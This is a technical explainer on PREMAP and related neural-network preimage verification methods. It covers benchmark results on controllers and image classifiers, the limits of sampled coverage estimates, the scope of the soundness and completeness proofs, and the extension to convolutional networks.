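Zhang and colleagues tested the multipliers on the digit classifier from 2023, again with either noise on every pixel or a patch of arbitrary pixels. They used neuron splitting and a target coverage of 75%.

| Alteration | Polytopes without β | Coverage | Time | Polytopes with β | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3.2 s | 2 | 100% | 3.2 s |
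| Noise 0.07 | 247 | 75.2% | 130.7 s | 40 | 75.6% | 29.0 s |
| Noise 0.08 | 522 | 75.1% | 305.9 s | 290 | 75.1% | 218.5 s |
| Noise 0.09 | 733 | 16.5% | 507.1 s | 563 | 75.1% | 365.6 s |
| 3 × 3 patch, centre | 1 | 100% | 2.6 s | 1 | 100% | 2.6 s |
| 4 × 4 patch, centre | 678 | 38.2% | 456.0 s | 678 | 42.7% | 514.3 s |
| 7 × 7 patch, corner | 7 | 84.2% | 6.1 s | 7 | 86.1% | 6.2 s |
| 8 × 7 patch, corner | 956 | 3.3% | 488.8 s | 954 | 21.4% | 676.7 s |

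With multipliers, the program needed about a sixth as many polytopes for noise of 0.07 and finished more than four times as fast. For noise of 0.09, coverage rose from 16.5% to 75.1%. The paper's introduction gives average gains of up to 58.6%, which matches the difference between these two figures, so it is a gain in percentage points in the most favourable case. Slightly tighter bounds can produce a change this large, because a linear bound on 784 inputs takes similar values at nearly all random points.

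The patch results are weaker. On the two hardest patches, the program reached its iteration limit both with and without multipliers. With multipliers, the run took 13% longer on the 4 × 4 patch and 38% longer on the 8 × 7 patch, although Zhang and colleagues describe the added computation as marginal.

The coverage figures for noise may also be too high. Björklund and colleagues explain that the original program draws its random points once and divides them between the two sides at every neuron split. If Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 points, as in 2023, then 563 polytopes had an average of 18 points each. The program uses the same points to tune the slopes and multipliers and to measure the result. With hundreds of adjustable numbers and so few points, it can fit a polytope to the sample while covering a smaller share of the surrounding volume. Björklund and colleagues give this risk of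 overfitting as a reason to draw new points. The bounds remain sound even if the estimated coverage is too high.

### Outer approximations from the same loop

For an outer approximation, the program uses linear upper bounds, tunes α to shrink each polytope, and splits the subregion where the polytope's estimated volume exceeds the preimage's by the most. The smoothed score and the multipliers change sign.

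For the first parking lot, a square of area 1, the plotted lines enclose an area of about 1.54 before tuning and 1.39 after. Splitting reduces this further, and with four polytopes the estimated coverage was 1.092.

Multipliers made almost no difference to outer approximations. In four patch tests, adding them left the number of polytopes and the coverage unchanged but made the runs take 6% to 10% longer. The tuned values of β were nearly always close to 0. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the objective is too flat there for gradient steps to make progress.

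The outer method handled much larger patches than the inner one. It reached a coverage of 1.249 with 317 polytopes for an 11 × 11 patch in the centre, and with 285 polytopes for a 16 × 16 patch in the corner. This is partly because an outer approximation can start from the whole box. If the preimage fills at least 80% of the box, the box itself has a coverage of at most 1.25 and meets the target without any linear bounds. This happened with a 10 × 10 patch in the centre and a 16 × 15 patch in the corner, so the researchers set stricter targets of 1.10 and 1.05 for these two.

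These results help to explain the low inner coverage for the 8 × 7 corner patch. The network classified at least about 80% of the random fillings of the 16 × 15 patch correctly. If the tests used the same image, the network very probably does at least as well on the much smaller patch. The inner coverage of 21.4% would then mean the bounds are too loose to verify most of the fillings that the network classifies correctly.

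### Parking, collision avoidance and the controllers

Zhang and colleagues used input splitting for the low-dimensional tasks. For parking, the input box was the full square from 0 to 2 in both coordinates. With coverage targets of 0.90 for inner and 1.10 for outer approximations, each lot required three or four polytopes and just over a second. Inner coverage ranged from 0.922 to 0.957, and outer coverage from 1.061 to 1.098.

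For the nine collision avoidance networks, the box covered relative altitudes from −8,000 to 8,000, climb rates for the aircraft itself from −100 to 100, and times from 0 to 40, with the other aircraft's climb rate fixed at 30. For the advisory "clear of conflict" and the same targets, the inner approximations averaged 15 polytopes, 10.8 seconds and 90.8% coverage. The 2023 version had averaged 12 polytopes, so the new score didn't reduce the number here. The outer approximation needed only one polytope, with a coverage of 1.041. Another advisory was harder, and for one network its outer approximation took 191 polytopes and 108 seconds.

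The controller tests again varied the range of one input at a time, with targets of 0.75 and 1.25 and a limit of 1,000 iterations.

| Controller | Hidden layers | Fixed ranges | Varied input | Wanted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 2 × 64 | cart position −1 to 1, cart velocity 0 to 2, pole angle −0.2 to 0 | angular velocity | push left |
| Lander | 2 × 64 | horizontal position −1 to 0, height 0 to 1, horizontal velocity 0 to 2, angle −1 to 0, angular velocity −0.1 to 0.1, both leg contacts 0.9 to 1 | vertical velocity | fire main engine |
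| Formation | 2 × 256 | leader: position −0.2 to 0 and 0 to 0.5, heading −1 to 0, velocity 0 to 0.2; follower: horizontal position 0.4 to 0.6, heading 0.2 to 0.5, velocity −0.5 to 0.5 | follower's vertical position | first rudder option and first throttle option |

The lander's box includes states that can't occur, such as both legs touching the ground while the craft is well above it. Measuring coverage by volume gives these states the same weight as possible ones.

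| Controller | Range | Inner polytopes | Coverage | Time | Outer polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | −2 to −1 | 25 | 76.6% | 13.3 s | 1 | 1.213 | 2.1 s |
| Pole | −2 to −0.5 | 42 | 75.0% | 19.7 s | 8 | 1.242 | 5.8 s |
| Pole | −2 to 0 | 66 | 75.5% | 30.6 s | 22 | 1.246 | 11.5 s |
| Lander | −1 to 0 | 18 | 75.4% | 14.5 s | 1 | 1.068 | 2.4 s |
| Lander | −2 to 0 | 67 | 75.1% | 48.5 s | 23 | 1.246 | 19.2 s |
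| Lander | −4 to 0 | 97 | 75.1% | 76.2 s | 90 | 1.249 | 72.3 s |
| Formation | −0.1 to 0.1 | 211 | 75.1% | 182.8 s | 20 | 1.242 | 18.7 s |
| Formation | −0.2 to 0.2 | 409 | 75.0% | 323.8 s | 23 | 1.241 | 24.8 s |
| Formation | −0.3 to 0.3 | 677 | 75.0% | 589.9 s | 43 | 1.244 | 41.5 s |

The program reached its target in every test. For the formation controller, the number of inner polytopes grew roughly in proportion to the range, and the widest range took 677 polytopes and 590 seconds. The 2023 version had stopped at 57.6% coverage on the widest range after about a thousand polytopes. But the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The 2023 version needed only 26 polytopes for the narrowest formation range and only 8 for the narrowest pole range. The new score did better whenever the researchers compared the two scores on the same task, so the other input ranges or some other settings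 probably changed between the papers.

As the researchers raised the inner target from 50% to 90%, the number of polytopes grew roughly linearly for the pole controller. For the formation controller, which has six output conditions instead of one, the number grew much faster as the target neared 90%.

### When to split inputs and when to split neurons

A user of PREMAP has to choose one kind of splitting for the whole run. Zhang and colleagues recommend input splitting for problems with few inputs and neuron splitting for problems with many.

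With few inputs, one cut can stabilise several neurons at once, but with 784 pixels it barely narrows any neuron's range. Trying every pixel would also take 1,568 trial polytopes for each cut, and Zhang and colleagues report that computing that many can easily exceed a graphics processor's memory.

Splitting on an unstable neuron makes that neuron exact however many inputs the network has, so the difficulty depends on how many neurons are unstable. A patch of 56 pixels that can take any value can make more neurons unstable than a small amount of noise on all 784 pixels. This fits the digit results, where noise of 0.07 on the whole image was much easier to handle than the 8 × 7 patch.

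The direct comparison in the 2025 paper supports the advice for few inputs. However, its figures for the three controllers are the same as in 2023, so they were almost certainly obtained without the smoothed score or the multipliers. How the two improved versions compare on these controllers is still unknown.

### PREMAP against INVPROP

INVPROP tightens the ranges of neurons by assuming an output condition, while PREMAP relies mainly on choosing good splits. On the parking task, INVPROP's outer approximations were tighter for all four lots, with an average coverage of 1.059 against PREMAP's 1.081, and took 0.84 seconds against 1.15. PREMAP's inner approximations covered more of every lot, with an average of 94.5% against INVPROP's 90.9%, and took 1.12 seconds against 2.40.

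For the controllers, Zhang and colleagues used the newer version of INVPROP in auto_LiRPA.

| Controller | Method | Inner polytopes | Coverage | Time | Outer polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | INVPROP | 81 | 76.0% | 19.8 s | 196 | 1.119 | 224.7 s |
| Pole | PREMAP | 25 | 76.6% | 13.3 s | 8 | 1.242 | 5.8 s |
| Lander | INVPROP | 256 | 75.6% | 325.2 s | 221 | 1.378 | 358.4 s |
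| Lander | PREMAP | 12 | 75.9% | 8.1 s | 90 | 1.247 | 50.2 s |
| Formation | INVPROP | 295 | 44.1% | 360.7 s | 205 | 1.876 | 361.2 s |
| Formation | PREMAP | 20 | 76.5% | 12.7 s | 13 | 1.232 | 8.8 s |

PREMAP was faster and used fewer polytopes in all six comparisons. On the formation controller, it covered 76.5% of the preimage in 13 seconds, while INVPROP covered 44.1% in six minutes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PREMAP was more precise and faster on every controller, but INVPROP's outer approximation for the pole was clearly tighter, though it took almost 40 times as long. PREMAP stops once it reaches 1.25, so its 1.242 doesn't show how tight its approximation could have become given as much time as INVPROP.

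Three of INVPROP's runs ended between 358 and 361 seconds, which suggests a time limit, so its coverage might have improved with more time. The comparison also doesn't list its input ranges, and PREMAP's two results for the pole match rows with different ranges in the earlier controller table, −2 to −1 for the inner approximation and −2 to −0.5 for the outer one. These details weaken the comparison, but the gaps on the lander and formation controllers are large enough that they are unlikely to reverse the result.

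Zhang and colleagues think PREMAP led because its choice of subregions and cuts outweighed INVPROP's tighter ranges. Their test compares two complete programs, so it doesn't separate these effects. They suggest combining PREMAP's splitting with INVPROP's tightening. In the left half of the example square, PREMAP's bound covers an area of 1, and the bound after three rounds of INVPROP's tightening covers 1.75 without another cut, which indicates what the combination could gain.

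Such a combination could also keep PREMAP's output format. Within a subregion, the program would assume that one output condition fails, tighten the ranges and compute a linear lower bound on that output. Every input that violates the condition would then have a bound of at most 0, so every point with a positive bound satisfies it. Repeating this for each condition and intersecting the resulting half-spaces with the subregion would give a single polytope inside the preimage. This would require a separate round of tightening for every output condition in every subregion, or six rounds per subregion for the formation controller.

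## What the soundness and completeness theorems say about coverage

In the 2025 PREMAP paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that their verification algorithm is sound and complete. The theorems apply to claims such as "at least 90% of the inputs in this box are safe", and guarantee them only if the program computes volumes exactly. They do not apply to the coverage figures in the results tables.

### Three claims with different support

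A PREMAP result combines three claims, each of which needs more than the one before.

| Claim | What a proof needs | Status in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Every point in the polytopes has a wanted output | valid linear bounds on each subregion | proved |
| The polytopes' volume is at least v | the exact volume of each polytope | proved only if the program computes exact volumes |
| The polytopes cover at least a share r of the preimage | exact polytope volumes and an upper limit on the preimage's volume | estimated |

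Zhang and colleagues stated the third claim explicitly in the 2023 version, where they define the coverage ratio and add that it serves "not as a measure for formal verification guarantees". The 2025 paper has the same definition without this remark.

### Exact volumes in the proof, estimates in the algorithm

The algorithm is sound (Proposition 7) because it returns "true" only if the exact volume of the polytopes is at least p times the volume of the box. The polytopes lie inside the preimage, so the preimage is at least that large, and the property holds.

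This matches the 2023 algorithm, which calculated the exact volume before returning "true". The algorithm printed in 2025 only compares an estimated volume with the threshold before returning "true", although the proof still refers to the exact volume.

Zhang and colleagues write that sampling doesn't affect the method's deterministic guarantees, because the estimated priority only guides the choice of subregion. That is correct for the priority, since a poor choice of subregion wastes time but can't add a wrong input to a polytope. But the method also uses sampling in its stopping test, where an error can change the answer.

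In the two-neuron example, the preimage fills 68.75% of the square, so the claim "at least 69% of the square is safe" is false. After three neuron splits, the polytopes together equal the preimage. The volume estimate from 10,000 random points then has a typical error of 0.46 percentage points, so about 30% of the time it reaches 69% and the 2025 algorithm wrongly returns "true". The algorithm would wrongly return "false" about as often for the true claim "at least 68.5% is safe".

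Restoring the exact volume calculation would fix this, and it looks feasible for the control networks. Each polytope from input splitting has at most two faces per input and one more per output condition. The pole controller has four inputs and one condition, so its four-dimensional polytopes have at most nine faces and 27 corners. The lander's eight-dimensional polytopes have at most 19 faces and 1,729 corners. Qhull, the program that the 2023 version used for volumes, should be able to handle polytopes of this size. The approach fails for images because a box in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners before any linear bound cuts it.

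### Three results at a 90% threshold

Zhang and colleagues report three tests of claims with p = 0.9.

| Network | Situation | Wanted output | Polytopes | Time | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | relative altitude −8,000 to 0, own aircraft climbing, other aircraft descending | clear of conflict | 6 | 5.6 s | 90.8% |
| Pole | cart right of centre and moving right, pole tilted right and swinging left | push left | 11 | 12.1 s | 90.0% |
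| Lander | left of the pad, moving right, falling at 1 to 2 units | fire main engine | 120 | 429.5 s | 90.0% |

The first result is the same as in the 2023 paper, including the number of polytopes and the running time. That paper describes the 90.8% as exact, so the result almost certainly counts as a proof. The other two results are new, and the paper doesn't say whether their volumes are exact. The figures don't show whether they are, because a program that checked exact volumes could also stop just above 90%.

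If they are estimates, they are too close to the threshold to support the claim. The 2025 paper treats the number of sample points, N, as a setting of the algorithm but gives no value for it. The 2023 experiments used N = 10,000. For a share near 90%, the typical error is then

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. A reported 90.0% means that the estimate was between 90.00% and 90.05%, so the true share could easily be 89.8%. An estimate of 90.8% would be 2.7 typical errors above the threshold, which is reasonably strong evidence even without an exact calculation.

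The error may be smaller than this because, according to the published pseudocode, the program draws N points in each subregion, not N in total. If the subregions were equal in size and each 90% covered, the typical error would fall to 0.09 percentage points with 11 subregions and 0.03 with 120. Even then, the pole's estimate would be at most about half a typical error above 90%, and the lander's would be less than two typical errors above it.

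### Repeated tests and reused points

These calculations assume a single test on a sample used for nothing else in the run. PREMAP tests the volume after every split and stops as soon as the estimate passes, which biases the final estimate upward.

Suppose the true share is 89.7% and barely changes over ten splits. If each test uses 10,000 new points, the chance of passing any one test is 16%, but the chance of passing at least one of the ten is 82%. The effect is weaker in PREMAP because only the two new subregions get new estimates after a split, so consecutive tests share most of their points.

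One simple remedy is to require a higher estimate. To keep the total risk of wrongly returning "true" below 1% over 1,000 tests with independent samples, each test should require about 91.3% instead of 90%. Another is to draw one new sample after the loop ends and use it only for the final figure. An estimate of 90.7% from 10,000 new points, or 90.07% from a million, would then support the 90% claim at 99% confidence.

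A new sample would also remove the inflation that comes from tuning and measuring on the same points. The amount of inflation depends on how freely the program can move each polytope's faces. In the pole tests, the single linear bound has four coefficients and a constant. However many slopes the program tunes, it can change only these five numbers, so it can't fit 10,000 points closely by chance.

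For digits, a linear bound has 785 coefficients, while the run with noise of 0.09 may have left an average of only 18 points per polytope. In 784 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 18 typical points into any two groups. The slopes and multipliers allow only some of these boundaries, so the actual bias is unknown.

Small preimages also make the coverage estimate less reliable, because only the sample points that land in the preimage contribute to it. If the preimage fills 1% of the box, about 100 of 10,000 points land in it, and a coverage estimate of 75% has a typical error of 4.3 percentage points. The program sets its target volume as r times the estimated volume of the preimage, so if no point lands in the preimage, the target is zero and the loop ends immediately, although the preimage may not be empty.

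### What a reported 100% shows

For the handwritten digit with noise of up to 0.04 per pixel, alpha-beta-CROWN returned "unknown", while Zhang and colleagues report that PREMAP's two polytopes cover 100% of the input region "up to sampling error".

If the polytopes covered 99.97% of the box, the chance that 10,000 random points would all land inside them would be 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, provided that the points are independent of the tuning. This gives the limit of about 0.03% on the missing share at 95% confidence. A million points would lower the limit to 0.0003% if they all landed inside.

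In 784 dimensions, a region can be very wide and still have a tiny volume. A cube with edges 98.9% as long as the box's fills less than 0.02% of the box (0.989⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 0.00017), so the sample could miss it entirely.

Taking more points doesn't help if the unsafe inputs are rare enough. Consider a linear bound that equals 700 at the centre of the box, where each of the 784 pixels can lower it by at most 1. Its minimum is −84, so the bound doesn't prove that the whole box is safe. By Hoeffding's inequality, however, the share of the box where it is negative is at most

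e^(−700² ÷ (2 × 784)),

which is less than 10⁻¹³⁵. The two programs' answers are therefore compatible. Alpha-beta-CROWN failed to exclude every counterexample, and PREMAP found that almost no random input falls outside its polytopes.

The same inequality can give a proved bound on volume in high dimensions without sampling. Let m be a linear bound's value at the centre of the box, and let sᵢ be the most that pixel i can change it. The bound is negative on at most a share e^(−m² ÷ (2S)) of the box, where S is the sum of the squares sᵢ². With 784 pixels and every sᵢ equal to 1, a central value of 100 proves that the bound is nonnegative on at least 99.8% of the box. The digit result would need 18 such terms, one for each of nine output conditions in each of two subregions. If the subregions fill the box with no gap, the sum of these terms is a proved upper limit on the share that the polytopes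 miss. The method gives nothing useful when m is small compared with √S, which is usual in the harder digit tests.

### Completeness requires fixing every unstable neuron

Zhang and colleagues define a complete algorithm as one that never returns "unknown" and returns "false" only when the property fails. Their algorithm is complete with neuron splitting (Proposition 8). Once it has fixed the sign of every unstable neuron, the linear bounds equal the network's output, and the polytopes are the exact preimage. If their volume is still below the threshold, the property is false.

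The algorithm also has an iteration limit and returns "unknown" when it reaches that limit, so the theorem describes a version without one. Fixing the signs of n unstable neurons can take 2ⁿ − 1 splits, so the limit of 1,000 iterations in these tests is guaranteed to be enough only if there are at most nine unstable neurons.

In practice some sign combinations never occur, and when the network has few inputs, most never do. But with 784 inputs, 50 neurons in the first layer can produce all 2⁵⁰ combinations. The digit run with noise of 0.09 took about 0.65 seconds per split, so 2⁵⁰ splits would take 23 million years at that speed. The theorem therefore guarantees that the search ends, but not that it reaches any particular coverage in a realistic number of steps.

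The paper claims only soundness for input splitting. Splitting the input may never eliminate every unstable neuron, and an inner approximation alone can't refute a claimed share. If the true share is 80% and the claimed share is 90%, the inner volume can approach 80% forever without showing that 80% is the limit.

### A cut can reduce the volume

Zhang and colleagues state in Proposition 9 that the two new polytopes after a cut together contain the old one. They conclude in Corollary 10 that the total volume never falls from one iteration to the next. They restrict both results to runs without random tuning of the slopes, but the results can fail even then.

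The proof relies on narrower neuron ranges giving tighter lines above and below each ReLU. This is true for the chord above, but for the line below it depends on how the slope is chosen. The program uses CROWN's rule, which changes the lower line's slope from 0 to 1 when a neuron's range narrows from [−2, 1.5] to [−1, 1.5], because the range now extends further above zero than below it. At h = −1/2, this loosens the lower bound from 0, the exact ReLU value, to −1/2.

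A network with one neuron is enough to lose volume this way. Let x₁ lie between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1/2, and let

g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Every input is in the preimage because g is never negative. On the whole box, which has area 3, the neuron's range is [−2, 1.5]. The slope is 0, so the lower bound on g is 0 and the polytope is the entire box. Cutting the box at x₁ = 0 gives a left half with range [−2, 0.5], which keeps the slope 0, so its polytope still covers that half. The right half has range [−1, 1.5], and its bound becomes x₁ + x₂. This bound is negative on a triangle of area 1/2, so the total area covered falls from 3 to 2.5. Cutting x₂ at its midpoint instead reduces the area further, to 2.34.

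PREMAP wouldn't cut this box, because the first polytope leaves no gap. But suppose a second output condition reduced the first polytope's area to, say, 2.9, slightly below full coverage. PREMAP could then cut the box, and the total area afterwards would be at most 2.5.

The main text of the 2025 paper is more cautious, noting that locally better bounds don't guarantee a larger total volume. The containment proof still holds because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. A program could make the corollary true by keeping the old polytope, restricting it to each half after a cut, and using the restricted polytope in any half where it is larger than the new one.

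### Where to cut for a neuron in a deeper layer

A more serious question concerns the containment proof itself. In deeper layers, the program replaces the bent boundary h = 0 with a flat one from the neuron's linear bounds, which satisfy

h_low(x) ≤ h(x) ≤ h_up(x).

The program can treat the neuron as on only where h is at least 0, which h_low(x) ≥ 0 guarantees, and as off only where h is at most 0, which h_up(x) ≤ 0 guarantees. In the 2024 preprint of the PREMAP paper, however, Zhang and colleagues give h_low(x) ≥ 0 for one side and −h_low(x) ≥ 0 for the other. They add that any linear function between the two bounds is a valid splitting plane for forming disjoint polytopes. Such a plane keeps the polytopes disjoint, but it doesn't guarantee the neuron's sign on both sides.

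A small network shows what can go wrong. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

u = ReLU(x)

h = 3/4 − u

g = 1/8 − ReLU(h).

The wanted inputs are those with x ≥ 5/8. Replacing u with its chord, (x + 1)/2, gives h_low = 1/4 − x/2, which is zero at x = 1/2. For x ≥ 1/2, a program that treats the second neuron as off computes ReLU(h) as 0 and g as 1/8, so it accepts the whole interval from 1/2 to 1. But at x = 1/2 the true h is 1/4 and g is −1/8. The inputs from 1/2 up to 5/8, a quarter of the accepted interval, are unwanted.

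Using the correct bound on each side avoids this error but loses some volume. With slope 1, h_up = 3/4 − x, so the off side begins at x = 3/4. Its polytope runs from 3/4 to 1 and covers two thirds of the preimage. The on side, x ≤ 1/2, contains none of the preimage. The remaining third lies in the strip between 1/2 and 3/4, which belongs to neither side. A program can recover that third by treating the strip as a separate subregion, where the neuron stays unstable until a later split.

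Another option is to keep the true condition h(x) ≤ 0 in the set's description. That is sound, and testing a point only requires running the network, but the pieces are no longer polytopes. If PREMAP sorts its sample points by the neuron's true sign, its coverage figures apply to these pieces and not to the polytopes it returns.

The 2023 paper is less specific and mentions using "linear lower/upper bounds" for the boundary, which is compatible with the correct choice. So the error may be in the published wording but not in the program. Input splitting doesn't involve these planes, so the question affects the digit tests but not the main controller results. It also matters for the later version of the program, because Ecosyste.ms' *Premap2* page lists the original repository among that version's components. Running the network on random points from each returned polytope would reveal any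 large error of this kind.

### Proving coverage with an outer approximation

Exact polytope volumes would settle the second claim in the table at the start of this section. A proof of coverage also needs an upper limit on the preimage's volume, and an outer approximation provides one. Since the preimage is no larger than the outer set,

coverage of the inner set ≥ inner volume ÷ outer volume.

In the two-neuron example, splitting one neuron gives an inner approximation of area 4/3, and the set x₁ ≤ 1/2 is an outer approximation of area 3. Their ratio proves that the inner approximation covers at least 44% of the preimage, while the true coverage is 48.5%. Applying the same split to the outer approximation reduces its area to 2.875 and raises the proven bound to 46%. Further splits close the gap between the bound and the true coverage.

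| Neuron splits | Inner area | Outer area | Proved coverage | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.875 | 46.4% | 48.5% |
| 2 | 2.08 | 2.875 | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 100% | 100% |

PREMAP already computes both inner and outer approximations. Dividing its inner coverage by its outer coverage cancels the unknown volume of the preimage, so we can calculate from the published figures how much coverage PREMAP could have proved if its polytope volumes had been exact.

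| Task | Inner coverage | Outer coverage | Coverage it could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average) | 94.5% | 1.081 | 87% |
| Collision avoidance (average) | 90.8% | 1.041 | 87% |
| Pole, widest range | 75.5% | 1.246 | 61% |
| Lander, narrowest range | 75.4% | 1.068 | 71% |
| Lander, widest range | 75.1% | 1.249 | 60% |
| Formation, widest range | 75.0% | 1.244 | 60% |

The controller figures are low mainly because of the targets. A run that stops at an inner target of 75% and an outer target of 1.25 can't prove much more than 60% coverage. A run with targets of 95% and 1.05 would prove 90%, but the number of polytopes grows quickly as the inner target approaches 100%, especially for the formation controller.

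### Two-sided bounds from boxes

Some verification programs track an inner and an outer volume from the start. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network's output is acceptable for a random input. If the input is drawn uniformly from a box, this probability is the fraction of the box that the preimage fills.

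Their program, PV, starts with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1. It repeatedly takes the boxes with the largest probability and computes bounds on g over each one. If the lower bound is at least 0, every input in the box is acceptable, and the program adds the box's probability to the lower limit. If the upper bound is negative, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper limit. Otherwise it splits the box in two and continues.

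PV uses only distributions for which a formula gives the probability of a box, so it needs no sampling, and the soundness proof applies to the numbers the program reports. For a uniform distribution, the formula is the product of the box's side lengths divided by the total volume. The accepted boxes also form an inner approximation, and dividing the lower bound by the upper bound gives their proved coverage.

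The two limits also allow a completeness theorem with input splitting. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV eventually settles a claim if the true value isn't at the threshold and the inputs where g equals 0 have probability zero. The bounds on g must also become exact as boxes shrink, and PV must keep cutting in every dimension, which it can do by regularly cutting the longest side. Under these conditions, PV eventually refutes a false claim by bringing the upper limit below the threshold, which PREMAP cannot do with its inner volume alone.

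Boxes describe a preimage less precisely than polytopes do. In the example, three input cuts divide the square into four equal squares. PV can accept the two on the left, which gives a lower limit of 50%, but it must leave the two on the right undecided. With the same cuts, PREMAP keeps a triangle in each of the two right-hand squares and reaches 58.3%.

The difference grows with the number of inputs. If a slanted boundary crosses a box with d inputs, dividing every side into n parts leaves on the order of nᵈ⁻¹ undecided boxes, which fill about 1/n of the original box's volume. Reducing that share to 1% takes about 100 boxes with two inputs and about 10¹⁴ with eight. A single linear bound can follow the same boundary closely if the network is nearly linear there. Choosing the cuts well reduces the number of boxes but doesn't remove the basic disadvantage.

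PV is nevertheless fast on problems of moderate size. In a robustness study of an aircraft collision avoidance network, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier program that divides the input space into polytopes. Boetius and colleagues also applied PV to fairness, where a typical requirement is that a disadvantaged group's approval rate is at least 80% of an advantaged group's. PV bounds the probabilities involved and then the ratio. It took under a minute to solve cases that FairSquare, an older fairness verifier, couldn't finish in 15 minutes.

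A preimage program could combine the two approaches by computing both lower and upper linear bounds on every subregion. The same splits would then give an outer set as well as PREMAP's polytopes. If the volumes were computed exactly, each run would give proved bounds on the preimage's volume and a proved lower bound on coverage.

### Rounding errors

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The usual binary format can't represent even 0.1 exactly. Tsao and Talbot (2026) warn in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that rounding errors can make verification unreliable. Boetius and colleagues say that their method could account for rounding but that they haven't done so.

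A single rounding in standard 32-bit arithmetic changes a number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. In a sum of 784 terms, the errors can add up to roughly 0.005% of the terms' total size, and each layer adds more. For volumes, this is negligible compared with a sampling error of 0.3 percentage points. It matters more for containment, because a single wrong point makes a containment claim false.

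Inner approximations are particularly vulnerable to rounding errors. A verifier often proves a property with some margin, but a polytope extends to the points where its computed bound is 0. If the bound is loose, the true output at those points is still positive, which leaves a margin for error. That margin shrinks as the bound tightens and disappears when the bound is exact, as it is once every neuron is fixed.

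A program can guard against rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A simpler method is to require each final bound to be at least some small margin that exceeds the possible error. In the example network, a margin of 0.0001 would move the hexagon's right edge from 0.5 to 0.49995. This edge has length 1, so the area lost there is 0.00005, or about 0.002% of the preimage's area of 2.75.

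## Scaling to convolutional image networks (2025–2026)

The original PREMAP could handle image classifiers only if they were fully connected, with every neuron receiving every value from the previous layer. Many image classifiers are convolutional instead. They slide small filters across the image, so each first-layer neuron depends on only a small square of pixels. Björklund and colleagues extended PREMAP to such networks in a paper posted in May 2025 and revised that October. They kept the loop and changed how a neuron split tightens other bounds, how the program draws sample points, and how it chooses the neuron to split. In a later, longer version, they call the program PREMAP2 and add confidence intervals and unequal weights for inputs.

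### Patch attacks as preimage problems

In a patch attack, someone alters a small part of an image, such as by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. A sunbeam can have the same effect without an attacker. To study such changes, the researchers define an input box in which the pixels of one patch can take any colour and all other pixels stay fixed. The preimage is the set of patch colourings that leave the network's answer correct. The images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 3,072 inputs. The patches range from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, so 27 to 108 of these inputs can vary.

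Other shapes also work. To model a sunbeam on a stop sign, the later version uses the original image as the lower limit and the same image with a white, pixelated triangle added as the upper limit.

A high share of safe fillings does not protect against an attacker, who picks the worst filling rather than a random one. A plain black sticker, for example, is a single corner of the box, so it has no volume and does not affect the share. The inner approximation can still show that a particular filling is safe, because the network provably classifies every filling inside it correctly.

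Each result also applies to only one patch position. A 4 × 4 patch has 29 × 29 = 841 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image. The new program averaged 187 seconds per case on its convolutional traffic-sign network, and at that rate, checking every position would take almost two days for one image.

### Passing a split backwards

Splitting on a neuron with input h fixes the sign of h on each side of the split. The 2025 PREMAP used this sign constraint through the multipliers β. The new version also uses it to narrow the ranges of earlier neurons and of the inputs.

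Take the side where h ≥ 0, and let z₁, …, z_m be the values in an earlier layer, with limits L_k ≤ z_k ≤ U_k. Backward substitution gives an upper bound h ≤ a·z + b, so a·z + b must be at least 0 on this side. To find a new limit for z_j, let every other term be as large as it can be:

c = sum over k ≠ j of max(a_k L_k, a_k U_k).

Then a_j z_j ≥ −(b + c), and the program updates

L_j ← max(L_j, −(b + c)/a_j) if a_j > 0,

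U_j ← min(U_j, −(b + c)/a_j) if a_j < 0.

On the other side, where h ≤ 0, the program uses the lower bound on h and the smallest values of the other terms. It then recomputes the ranges of the later layers from the narrower ranges. Dividing by a very small a_j can magnify rounding errors, so the program pads values near zero, which loosens the bounds slightly.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let

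h = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1

k = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1.

Both neurons are unstable, since h ranges from −4 to 2 and k from −2 to 4. Suppose the program splits on h and takes the side where h ≥ 0. For x₁, a = 2, b = −1 and c = 1, so the new lower limit is −(−1 + 1)/2 = 0. With x₁ between 0 and 1, k ranges from 0 to 4, so this one split makes both neurons stable.

The sign of h is part of the subregion's definition, so this step can't admit unwanted inputs the way assuming the wanted output would. Zhou and colleagues use the same calculation to shrink a box, but with an output condition instead of a neuron's sign.

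With many inputs, the step often changes nothing. If h is the sum of 48 inputs, each between 0 and 1, minus 24, then h ≥ 0 only implies that each input is at least 24 − 47 = −23, which is weaker than the lower bound of 0 it already has. The other 47 inputs can make up for a low value of any one input.

### Keeping enough sample points

The original program divides one fixed set of points at every split, so ten even splits leave about 10 of 10,000 points in each subregion.

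The new version draws more points when a subregion has too few. It starts with rejection sampling, which draws points uniformly from the subregion's input box and keeps those with the neuron signs that the splits require. After several splits nearly every draw is rejected, so the program switches to hit-and-run sampling. This method starts at a point inside the polytope defined by the split conditions, picks a random direction, and finds where the line through the point in that direction crosses the polytope's boundary. It then moves to a uniformly random point on the segment between the two crossings and repeats.

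Successive hit-and-run points lie close together, so the program takes several steps before recording one. The recorded points approach a uniform distribution as the number of steps grows. With too few steps, they stay near their starting points and can distort the estimate. Hit-and-run also doesn't measure the polytope's volume, so the program has to get it another way, such as from the share of points that fell on each side of earlier splits.

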